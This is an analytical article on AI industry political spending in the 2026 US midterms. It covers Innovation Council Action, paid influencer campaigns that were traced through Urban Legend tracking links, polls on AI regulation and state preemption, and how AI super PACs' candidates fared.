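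Sacks had a point that a company can decline to build a model it thinks is too dangerous. But if Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, one of them might build the dangerous model a few months later, which is why the executives wanted a common rule. A rule can be necessary and also benefit the large companies that asked for it, so showing that they would profit doesn't settle whether the rule is a good idea.

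Even some critics of the companies thought Sacks had chosen the wrong term. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that the industry did not need to capture anything, because it "has custody, as the father of the regulations". He disliked the result as much as Sacks did and called it "regulatory robbery".

Sacks's preference for liability partly conflicts with the White House framework, which would stop states from penalizing developers when other people misuse their models. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might find it harder to hold the developer responsible under state law. Liability would then deter companies from selling defective products but do much less to prevent misuse, which was one of safety advocates' main fears.

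### Who was attacking AI safety advocates

After Coxon's resignation, a wave of posts on X attacked people who warn about AI. Tyler Johnston investigated their origin for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, the watchdog nonprofit he founded. He wanted to know whether the posts came from honest skeptics or from a coordinated campaign with ties to the industry and the White House.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. In one, the accounts accused effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much work on AI safety, of being a "doomer cult". In others, they tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticized METR, which evaluates AI models, or argued, as Sacks had, that existing liability law could replace regulation.

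Some of these attacks were old. In November 2025 Sacks claimed that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had paid for a global public relations campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). The poll can't show that a foundation's grants caused this difference.

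Johnston found that every line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. He concluded that an overlapping web of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced and spread much of the criticism. He named Innovation Council Action as part of this web, along with Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. But he also found that commentators with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had posted heavily, as had a few people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

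This is good evidence that the group joined in, but weaker evidence that organizations like it were responsible for the backlash, because Johnston looked for accounts that were promoting the criticism and then examined who ran them. That method can identify prominent critics, but he would have needed something like a random sample of posts to estimate what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties.

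The spike is also easy to explain without coordination. A resignation that drew 173 million views would have prompted a burst of posts from supporters and critics anyway, and people who listen to the same podcast and support the same president often repeat each other's arguments without being paid.

### How links led to Urban Legend

On November 16, Model Republic published a second study, by Philip Dowdell, with better evidence of payment. It reported that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money over more than a year to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles. It attributed at least two dozen AI campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company that recruits influencers for political and other causes. Each campaign promoted a different web page, and the latest ended on November 10, a week after the midterms.

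Dowdell found the campaigns by checking where links in the posts led before they reached the article. On a typical post, the process worked like this:

1. An influencer posts a shortened link on X, usually one made with the service Bitly.
2. A reader clicks the link, and it sends the reader's browser to a tracking address at a site called mycreator.studio. That address includes a code for the influencer and the campaign.
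3. The tracking site immediately forwards the browser to the article, usually too fast for the reader to notice.

Many websites track clicks, but it was unusual that an intermediary, separate from the site carrying the article, tracked them here. An intermediary that pays influencers for each click needs to know who sent each reader. In its terms, Urban Legend promised influencers "fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. Dowdell found those terms in an archived copy of the company's software from December 2023.

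Dowdell had several reasons to connect the tracking site to Urban Legend. WIRED had identified another web address that the company used in 2022, and links to that address had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. One influencer who told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had used such links. Many links that pass through the tracking site also end with a label naming "urban_legend" as the source of the click, and Dowdell found none that named only a different company.

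The evidence that Urban Legend ran the tracking is therefore strong. It is much better than the evidence in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), an earlier Model Republic article about conservative influencers who opposed a bill to restrict chip exports to China. That article relied on suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen people. Similar wording might come from a shared press release or from people copying each other, but an influencer is unlikely to get a personal tracking code by accident.

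A tracking code doesn't prove that an influencer was paid for a particular post, because Urban Legend paid by results and a post that nobody clicked might have earned nothing. But one influencer who had shared more than 100 of these links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the company. That makes payment the most likely explanation for the campaigns as a whole.

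Some of the promoted articles may have been advertising as well. The site Trending Politics filed four of five promoted articles under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Another site, Upward News, sells advertising written to look like editorials. It published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend's first link to the article was created within two and a half hours.

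### From the links to Innovation Council Action

Dowdell's evidence about the group is less direct. Some of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser, which gives the group an obvious reason to have paid for those campaigns. But the codes in the links identify the influencer and the campaign, not Urban Legend's client.

Someone else could have paid to promote Schachtel's articles. He could have done it himself, the publisher could have done it to increase traffic, or a company that liked his argument could have done it without telling him. A contract, invoice or bank record would identify the client, and a former Urban Legend employee might, but no such evidence has appeared in public.

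The evidence is stronger for the other nonprofit in the study, Build American AI, which belongs to Leading the Future's network. One of the posts was labeled as an ad and named the organization. There is no comparable disclosure for Innovation Council Action. WIRED had separately connected Build American AI to lifestyle influencers on Instagram, in a report reproduced by Tech Oversight (2026). One of them told her 412,000 followers in April that it was "important we invest in American AI". She labeled the post as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser.

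Model Republic published a separate, possibly more relevant article about the group before the midterms or just after them. Hashim described it on November 6 as evidence "suggesting" that a paid influencer campaign had amplified some of the videos on the group's social media accounts. If so, there is more reason to suspect the group here than in the case of Schachtel's articles, because few other people would have as much reason to promote its posts. But many of the videos showed Sacks or Huang, who had wealthy admirers of their own. The evidence makes it likely that somebody paid to spread the group's message, and somewhat less likely that the group itself paid.

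The type of client is also hard to guess from the choice of marketing firm, because Urban Legend has had a wide range of clients, sometimes with conflicting aims. Most of its campaigns had nothing to do with AI, and three of those that did promoted articles that urged caution or supported safety measures. Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the FBI director, shared Urban Legend links until November 2024. Budowich was once Trump Jr.'s chief of staff, but this connection adds little evidence because Trump Jr. stopped posting the links well before the group existed.

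Some later coverage was more definite than the study. TechRadar wrote in its headline that influencers "were paid", but used the word "reportedly" in its summary (Udinmwen (2026), in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*). It put the influencers' reach at 14 million followers. That number probably exaggerates the audience, since people often follow several similar accounts and most followers miss any given post. Cybernews also wrote "paid influencers" in its headline and "allegedly" in its summary (Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*).

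The Urban Legend campaigns used real people posting under their own accounts. They were separate from a network of fake accounts that defended Huang and attacked lawmakers over chip exports. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced that network to an Israeli influence operation.

Urban Legend declined to comment on Dowdell's findings. The websites that carried the suspected paid articles did not respond to him. Innovation Council Action did not respond to Hashim's request for comment in November.

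### Whether Model Republic is a fair judge

Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, has a side in this dispute and good reasons to want the industry's campaigns to look dishonest. It describes itself as a watchdog that works to "counter corporate propaganda" and advocates for responsible development of AI. Johnston, who runs it, came from advocacy work at The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat.

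The Midas Project's own funding also matters, because Johnston's main argument was about tracing the money. In *The Midas Project*, an early appeal for donations, Johnston wrote that the project had about $50,000 "in the bank and pending grants", enough for roughly a year. That would have been a tiny fraction of what the AI industry's political groups later raised, though it is weak evidence of the project's current budget. If the project's donors also support AI safety organizations, Sacks could fairly complain that one side of the argument is paying to investigate the other. Johnston conceded part of this when he wrote that many well-funded groups were trying to spread their message about AI risk.

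These interests matter much less for the redirects than for the conclusions the project draws from them. Model Republic published the data behind the November study, and anyone with some technical skill can check where a working link goes. It also reported the three safety-minded campaigns, which did not help its case. But the September study depended on Johnston's judgment at almost every step, including which words to search for, which accounts to include and what counted as a tie to the industry. A researcher suspicious of AI safety groups could have made different choices and found different connections.

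Supporters of AI regulation have benefited from paid posts too. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) found that one of the year's campaigns paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation of AI. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes the political influencer industry as opaque and worth many millions of dollars, with many kinds of clients.

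Weak enforcement helps keep this industry opaque. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose paid endorsements but does not enforce the rule very well, according to a WIRED article quoted by INDY Week. Influencers also put a sponsor's message into their own words, which makes ads hard for even careful readers to recognize. In California, a state agency investigated undisclosed posts by influencers whom Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid, but closed the case without fines, as Linzer and colleagues note.

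### What a campaign like this might cost

Even if the group did pay Urban Legend, it probably spent little compared with its $100 million pledge. Dowdell found just over 8,000 posts that used the tracking site, across all of Urban Legend's clients. Prices elsewhere in the industry give a rough idea of what such posts cost. Bensinger and Thompson reported that a progressive group paid creators up to $30 per post about the cost of living, and that an unidentified nonprofit offered up to $1,500 per video about voting by mail.

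At $30 each, 8,000 posts would cost $240,000. At $1,500 each, they would cost $12 million, which is far too high an estimate of Innovation Council Action's spending, because most of the posts had nothing to do with AI and the study connects the group to only some of the rest. Urban Legend's fee would be extra, and well-known influencers can charge more than ordinary creators. But the group would have needed to pay premium prices for thousands of posts to spend even a tenth of its pledge this way.

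## What polls showed about voters, and where Republicans disagreed

Most Americans, including most Republicans, wanted the government to do more about AI in 2026. On March 30, the day after Innovation Council Action's launch, Quinnipiac University published a poll in which 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 13% thought it was doing enough. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers made the calls a week earlier, so respondents were not reacting to the group.

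The majority that Birnbaum mentioned in Bloomberg's launch story expected AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life. When Quinnipiac asked the same people about health care, they were almost evenly divided.

Other pollsters asked different questions and also found majorities favoring caution. In May, Fox News asked voters whether AI rules should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In September, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results by party.

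| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | Answer | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 59% | 88% |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Oppose an AI data center in their community | 65% | 56% | 78% |
| Fox News, May 15–18 | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 80% | 77% | 83% |
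| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 54% | 76% |

The margin of error is about three points for each full sample and larger for the results by party. These answers don't show which laws respondents would support. A Republican who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough might have been satisfied with the White House framework, which included protections for children.

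The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a question closer to the group's message. In February and March, only 7% of Republicans thought the government had done too much to regulate AI, while 53% said it had done too little and 39% said about the right amount. The group was promising to eliminate "red tape," a problem that few Republicans saw. The 39% who were satisfied were a more promising audience, because ads could warn them about future rules.

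Results on data centers varied more. In a Politico poll, 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to a monthly energy bill. Quinnipiac found only 24% support even though it didn't mention a cost, perhaps because many people already assumed there would be one.

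### National rules and blocked states

Two polls on preemption in November 2025 seem to contradict each other. For one of them, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24 on behalf of TechNet, a technology industry association. According to TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% preferred a single national policy on AI development to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies".

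The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative organization that opposes preemption, commissioned the other poll from YouGov. YouGov asked voters whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Overall, 57% opposed this and 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure.

Both sponsors chose wording that helped them. TechNet offered no "don't know" option, and the only alternative it gave people was fifty separate policies. The institute didn't mention a federal rule that would replace the state laws, and some people may have objected only to putting AI policy in a military bill.

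Annenberg used more neutral wording, asking whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Of respondents, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure, 78% chose the federal government, not far from TechNet's result. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), Trump voters also preferred federal to state regulation, by 59% to 24%.

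Voters probably do prefer national rules, but that doesn't mean they want to stop states from acting. Someone could reasonably want Congress to lead and still want to keep a state law until Congress passes something better. The White House asked for both a light national standard and limits on the states, and neither sponsor's question described that combination.

### Beating China and keeping AI safe

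Most voters shared the group's goal of beating China in AI. In TechNet's poll, 69% were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. That concern doesn't show that they wanted fewer rules, because a person can want both American leadership and strict safety testing, and will say yes to each if asked about them separately.

In a March 2025 Change Research poll, a majority of voters supported keeping America's lead in AI, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. The firm posed the choice again to 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

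Safety can look even more popular when a question leaves out the trade-offs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advocates AI safeguards, had Morning Consult survey 750 Republican voters on May 8–10. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), respondents chose between two quotations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe" won 71%, and David Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" won 12%. The wording favored Bessent's quotation, since almost anyone would choose a promise of safety over a slang phrase. Morning Consult also conducted TechNet's poll, so both sides got encouraging numbers from the same firm.

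Politico asked voters to weigh AI safety against competition with China, and the result was much closer. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first even if China developed AI faster. Competition with China was therefore probably the group's best argument, but even with it the group could expect only an even split among the president's most committed supporters.

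### Candidates backed by the industry

Politico also polled voters on the kind of support the group was offering. In hypothetical contests, people were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules than one backed by a group seeking stricter rules (*Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms*, 2026). The pollster, Public First, is not the AI safeguards network of the same name.

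Real voters usually don't get that information. Only 9% of people in the same poll had heard of Leading the Future, which had already raised more than $75 million. If a committee with a vague name ran an ad about immigration or the president's endorsement, viewers would not learn from it that the ad had anything to do with AI. The sponsor becomes a liability only if an opponent makes it an issue, as Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged his party to do.

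By September, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

Democrats did not clearly benefit from this. In a New York Times/Siena poll published on September 15, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) pointed out that it was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party, and 39% did. A Republican group could therefore have argued that Democrats would handle AI badly, even though its own policy was unpopular.

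### Republicans for and against preemption

Trump, Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz led the Republican push to override state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise joined them in November 2025, when he showed interest in adding preemption to the defense bill. Like Innovation Council Action, they cited the patchwork of state laws and the race with China. Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor of Florida, partly agreed with them.

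Their Republican opponents had different reasons, and some would have been easier to win over than others. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own, because she wanted to protect children and Tennessee's creative artists in the meantime. A strong federal law might have satisfied her. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then a member of the House, defended states' rights in general. She wrote that states should keep the power to make laws on AI "and anything else" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*), so no federal standard that overrode state law would have satisfied her.

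Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also opposed Trump's efforts. Outside government, Steve Bannon criticized them, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks, whom he called "a representative of Big Tech" with interests opposed to those of Trump's base.

The dispute reached Utah's Republican legislature in early 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced HB 286, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for reducing harm to children and the public. The White House told Utah Republicans in a one-sentence memo that the bill was "unfixable", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll*. The institute accused the White House of breaking its promise to leave state child-safety laws alone, though that promise did not cover the bill's provisions on risks to the general public. Fiefia told Politico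 it was "disappointing to see an unelected federal bureaucrat discourage states" from dealing with local problems.

### The trouble with scoring Republicans

These divisions would have made the group's planned scorecard hard to use. A Republican in a closely divided House district might vote with Trump on taxes and immigration but support a law like Fiefia's. If the group attacked that member, a Democrat could win the seat and Republicans could lose their majority, which the White House had feared from Leading the Future. If it spared the member, other Republicans would see that they could ignore the score.

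Incumbents in heavily Republican districts were safer targets, because the group could support a primary challenger there without helping Democrats. But most primary voters probably wanted more AI regulation, so AI would have been an awkward reason to give them for replacing an incumbent. The group could instead have attacked the incumbent for disloyalty to Trump, which might have worked well.

Many of the best-known dissenters were also not running for Congress in 2026. Greene had resigned from the House in January, and DeSantis was a governor nearing the end of his final term. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri, another Republican critic of the AI industry, had both won six-year Senate terms in 2024. The group would have had to make examples of less prominent lawmakers, which would have been less intimidating.

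Keeping the scores current would also have been difficult. By May, White House officials had said that Trump was considering government tests of advanced models before release, according to the background ARI gave its respondents. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) recounts that in the fall he argued AI companies should "self-regulate". A lawmaker who supported mandatory testing all year could have disagreed with the president in March, been close to his position in May and disagreed with him again by October.

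### Votes, advertising and the group's decision

None of these polls measured how much AI influenced anyone's vote. In the Fox poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but people can say that about many issues. Grocery prices or abortion may still lead someone who wants stricter AI rules to vote for a candidate who opposes them.

Polls also provide little evidence of what $100 million in advertising could have done. TechNet's survey offers a small clue. Morning Consult asked respondents twice whether they supported a single national policy. In between, it showed them more than ten statements and questions, nearly all favorable to national rules, and support rose only from 71% to 75%. Months of television ads might do more, although opponents would also advertise.

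Opinion sometimes changed quickly. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that Republicans' net view of AI (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share) rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October. Trump held an AI summit between the two polls, so he may have persuaded some of them. But the figure had been +17 the previous December, and the September low may just have reflected the alarm after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

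Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an observer who called the industry's spending "a real experiment" in whether money can sway races. She thought one of its main purposes was to send a message to other candidates, as Fairshake had done, which doesn't require the policy to be popular.

No direct evidence shows that bad polls led Innovation Council Action to pull back from the midterms. Nobody from the group appears to have said that polling changed its plans, and no donor has described withholding money because of it. The group did take down web pages that called worries about AI "hoaxes", and Innovation Council PAC closed a month after the March poll, but both have other possible explanations.

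The timing also counts against the theory. In April 2025, months before Sacks and Budowich discussed the project, a Quinnipiac poll found that 69% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and the founders still went ahead. Leading the Future faced the same public opinion and still spent heavily on primaries. Public opinion would explain the difference between the two groups only if Budowich or his donors worried about it more than Leading the Future did, and there is no evidence of that.

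## What rival AI groups spent and how their candidates did

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Meta's committees worked on state races, and by August AI super PACs on both sides were spending heavily on those races, according to Chenoweth (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

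| Group | Aim | Main donors | Raised or pledged | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A light national AI standard that overrides state laws | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | $125 million from these donors (November 2, 2026) | More than $24 million on primaries (June 30) and about $10 million on the general election (November 5) |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without them | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; others undisclosed | $40 million from Anthropic (November 2, 2026) | Nearly $28 million, including allied safety groups (June 26) |
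| Meta's committees | State candidates friendly to the industry | Meta | $65 million (spring 2026) | Scattered across state records |
| Innovation Council Action | Trump's AI agenda | Undisclosed | More than $100 million pledged (March 29, 2026) | None found (November 6) |

Adding up the filings of every committee in a network would overstate its spending. Leading the Future's main super PAC had paid out about $52 million by early November, but Koltai found that $40 million went to two other super PACs in the network, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Those two then bought ads with the money and reported it again.

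The network again announced raising more than the filings show. In April it put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million, according to Axios.

The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Matt Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. This practice can make spending hard to follow, and a watchdog alleged that it broke disclosure rules.

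### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections, Sledge reported. The company had explained in February that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, according to Michigan Public.

The condition limits how Anthropic's money can be spent, but the gift can still help the network's election work. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff, research and policy ads, the nonprofit can save other donors' money for campaigns. The gift also helps the nonprofit keep election work below half of its total spending. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action had given its three super PACs $24.3 million by early November, so it needed to spend at least that much on other things. $40 million that it could not use on elections would more than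 cover that amount.

The nonprofit seems to have had enough other money to meet the condition. Anthropic had announced only its first $20 million by April, so if Brad Carson's figure that month of more than $50 million in cash was right, at least $30 million had come from elsewhere. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X were among the donors, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit kept Anthropic's money separate from the rest.

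OpenAI's connection to the races came through its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave their own money. If Public First Action kept its promise, none of Anthropic's corporate money paid for campaign ads, although Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. News reports that described the races as Anthropic against OpenAI, as many did, were therefore a little misleading.

### The fight over Alex Bores

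The two networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, while Public First supported him.

Sources agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, but they disagree about the money spent for him:

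- $19 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, which appeared three days after the vote
- about $15 million, according to Stan in November
- about $13 million, if one subtracts Leading the Future's share from the $21.3 million that Sledge counted for both networks.

Much of the disagreement is over which groups to count. Rogelberg included every super PAC that favored AI safeguards, while Stan and Sledge counted only the Public First network. Stan's and Sledge's figures still differ by about $2 million. The reason is less clear, but Stan's figure may include some transfers between committees.

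On any of these counts, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, but he lost the June 23 election to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher also had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. With that added to Leading the Future's spending, the totals for the two sides are roughly equal. Lasher had also been the favorite, according to Rogelberg, so his win doesn't show that either network changed the outcome.

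Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the network gained little on policy. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, and he told the two AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He also supported a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not. The AI policy writer Dean Ball therefore suggested that the network might have done better to support Bores, according to an article reposted by Encode AI, which advocates AI safeguards.

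Asked about the network's win, Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had backfired and lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of the seat. Bores thought the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". Both men had an interest in saying so. The attacks may well have made Bores better known, but so did at least $13 million of favorable advertising, and nobody can separate their effects.

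Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought the two groups were really addressing other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them not to write AI laws without the industry, and Public First was promising to defend them if they did. If so, the race may have gone better for the industry than it looks. A state legislator considering an AI bill will notice that Lasher won on the same platform, but may also notice that the person who wrote the law is not going to Congress.

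### South Carolina

Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive November race was for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs in the network spent $4.8 million to support Graham, according to Stan. The day after the vote, White (2026) put the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. That total covers both Graham's primary runoff and the general election, so the network spent less than $4.1 million on the general election, unless White's count missed some late ads.

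Andrews's nickname for her opponent shows that she thought data centers were a useful line of attack, even in a conservative state, but it is weak evidence that they decided the race. Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans that night in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where the AI groups had spent little or nothing. A national swing that large could have beaten Graham regardless of the nickname.

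Voters often couldn't judge AI policy from the ads. Koltai found that Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs did the same in Texas, tailoring ads for a Republican and a Democrat to each party's view of Trump.

### Mostly safe seats

South Carolina was an exception. Five days before the election, Sledge reported that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly competitive ones, and then cut back sharply. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny. Its final general election total was about $10 million, most of it in safe seats, and it still had just over $20 million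 left.

Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the new data centers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

Leading the Future had another reason to avoid close races. It wanted allies in both parties, and backing either candidate in a race that could decide control of Congress antagonizes the other party. It had already angered the White House by seeming likely to help Democrats. Supporting safe incumbents offends almost nobody, and those incumbents are certain to vote on AI bills the next year. The spending figures fit this explanation as well as they fit Claypool's.

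Because Innovation Council Action is devoted to Trump, it could have spent all its money on vulnerable Republicans without upsetting anyone whose support it needed. That makes its absence from those races more striking than Leading the Future's.

### Molly White's counts

White runs Tech Influence Watch, which tracks political spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. The headline of her first article after the vote put their combined spending at $250 million. Her fuller analysis of November 13, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), attributed $170 million of that to crypto. The remaining $80 million roughly matches the $79 million in AI money that Stan cites.

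Crypto and AI spending should be considered separately because one crypto race distorts the combined results. On November 4, White reported that the crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending against Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio, and this was far more than the groups spent on any other race.

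The AI money in the competitive races that White described that day was much smaller:

| Race | AI money | Whom it was meant to help | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million, Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000, Public First (primary) | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
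| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000, Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000, Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000, Leading the Future (primary) | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000, Public First (primary) | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
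| Iowa Senate | $171,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000, mainly Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |

These sums come to about $7.6 million for candidates who lost in November and $1.5 million for candidates who won. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules. All of the money for winning candidates came from groups that favor safeguards, but that probably has more to do with party than with AI. Two of the three winners were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, and a Republican whom Public First helped in Alabama lost.

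The table leaves out You Can Push Back, a super PAC that spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds it, but it works mainly on AI regulation, so it could count toward either industry. White also did not yet have results for four close races.

Both sides still claimed some success. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. A spokesman for the crypto group Fairshake told an industry newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

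White sorted Fairshake's races by how close forecasters had expected them to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. White's categories add up to 84 wins in 92 races, so she and the spokesman counted slightly differently. The 92% is roughly accurate, but most of the wins came in races that Fairshake's candidates were already expected to win.

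### Who won Congress, and the votes on data centers

Democrats won both chambers. They will have 56 Senate seats and their largest House majority since 1990, according to *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026). The morning after the vote, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cited an Associated Press estimate of about 255 House seats. Democrats won 257 in 2008, so if Greenwood is right, the final number must have been somewhat higher than the estimate.

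AI does not seem to have driven this result. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed it to frustration over high prices, the war in Iran and government corruption. In research by the polling firm Blue Rose that Rogelberg cited in June, AI had grown in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Concern grew after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, but from a low starting point.

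Voters were clearer about data centers, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Ballot measures are better evidence than polls because the votes have consequences. But measures reach the ballot mainly where people are already angry about a project, so these results don't represent the whole country. Voters could also consistently oppose a data center and support federal preemption, because the White House framework would have let states keep their zoning powers over data centers.

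### Whether MAGA Inc. held back

Republicans worried for months that MAGA Inc., Trump's own super PAC, which Taylor Budowich had once run, would not spend its money. It had more than $400 million at the end of July. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Republicans fear Trump will keep super PAC money* reported in September that Trump had to approve the spending personally and that party leaders suspected he meant to keep much of the money. Some people around him thought he might want it for legal fees, his presidential library or a chosen successor.

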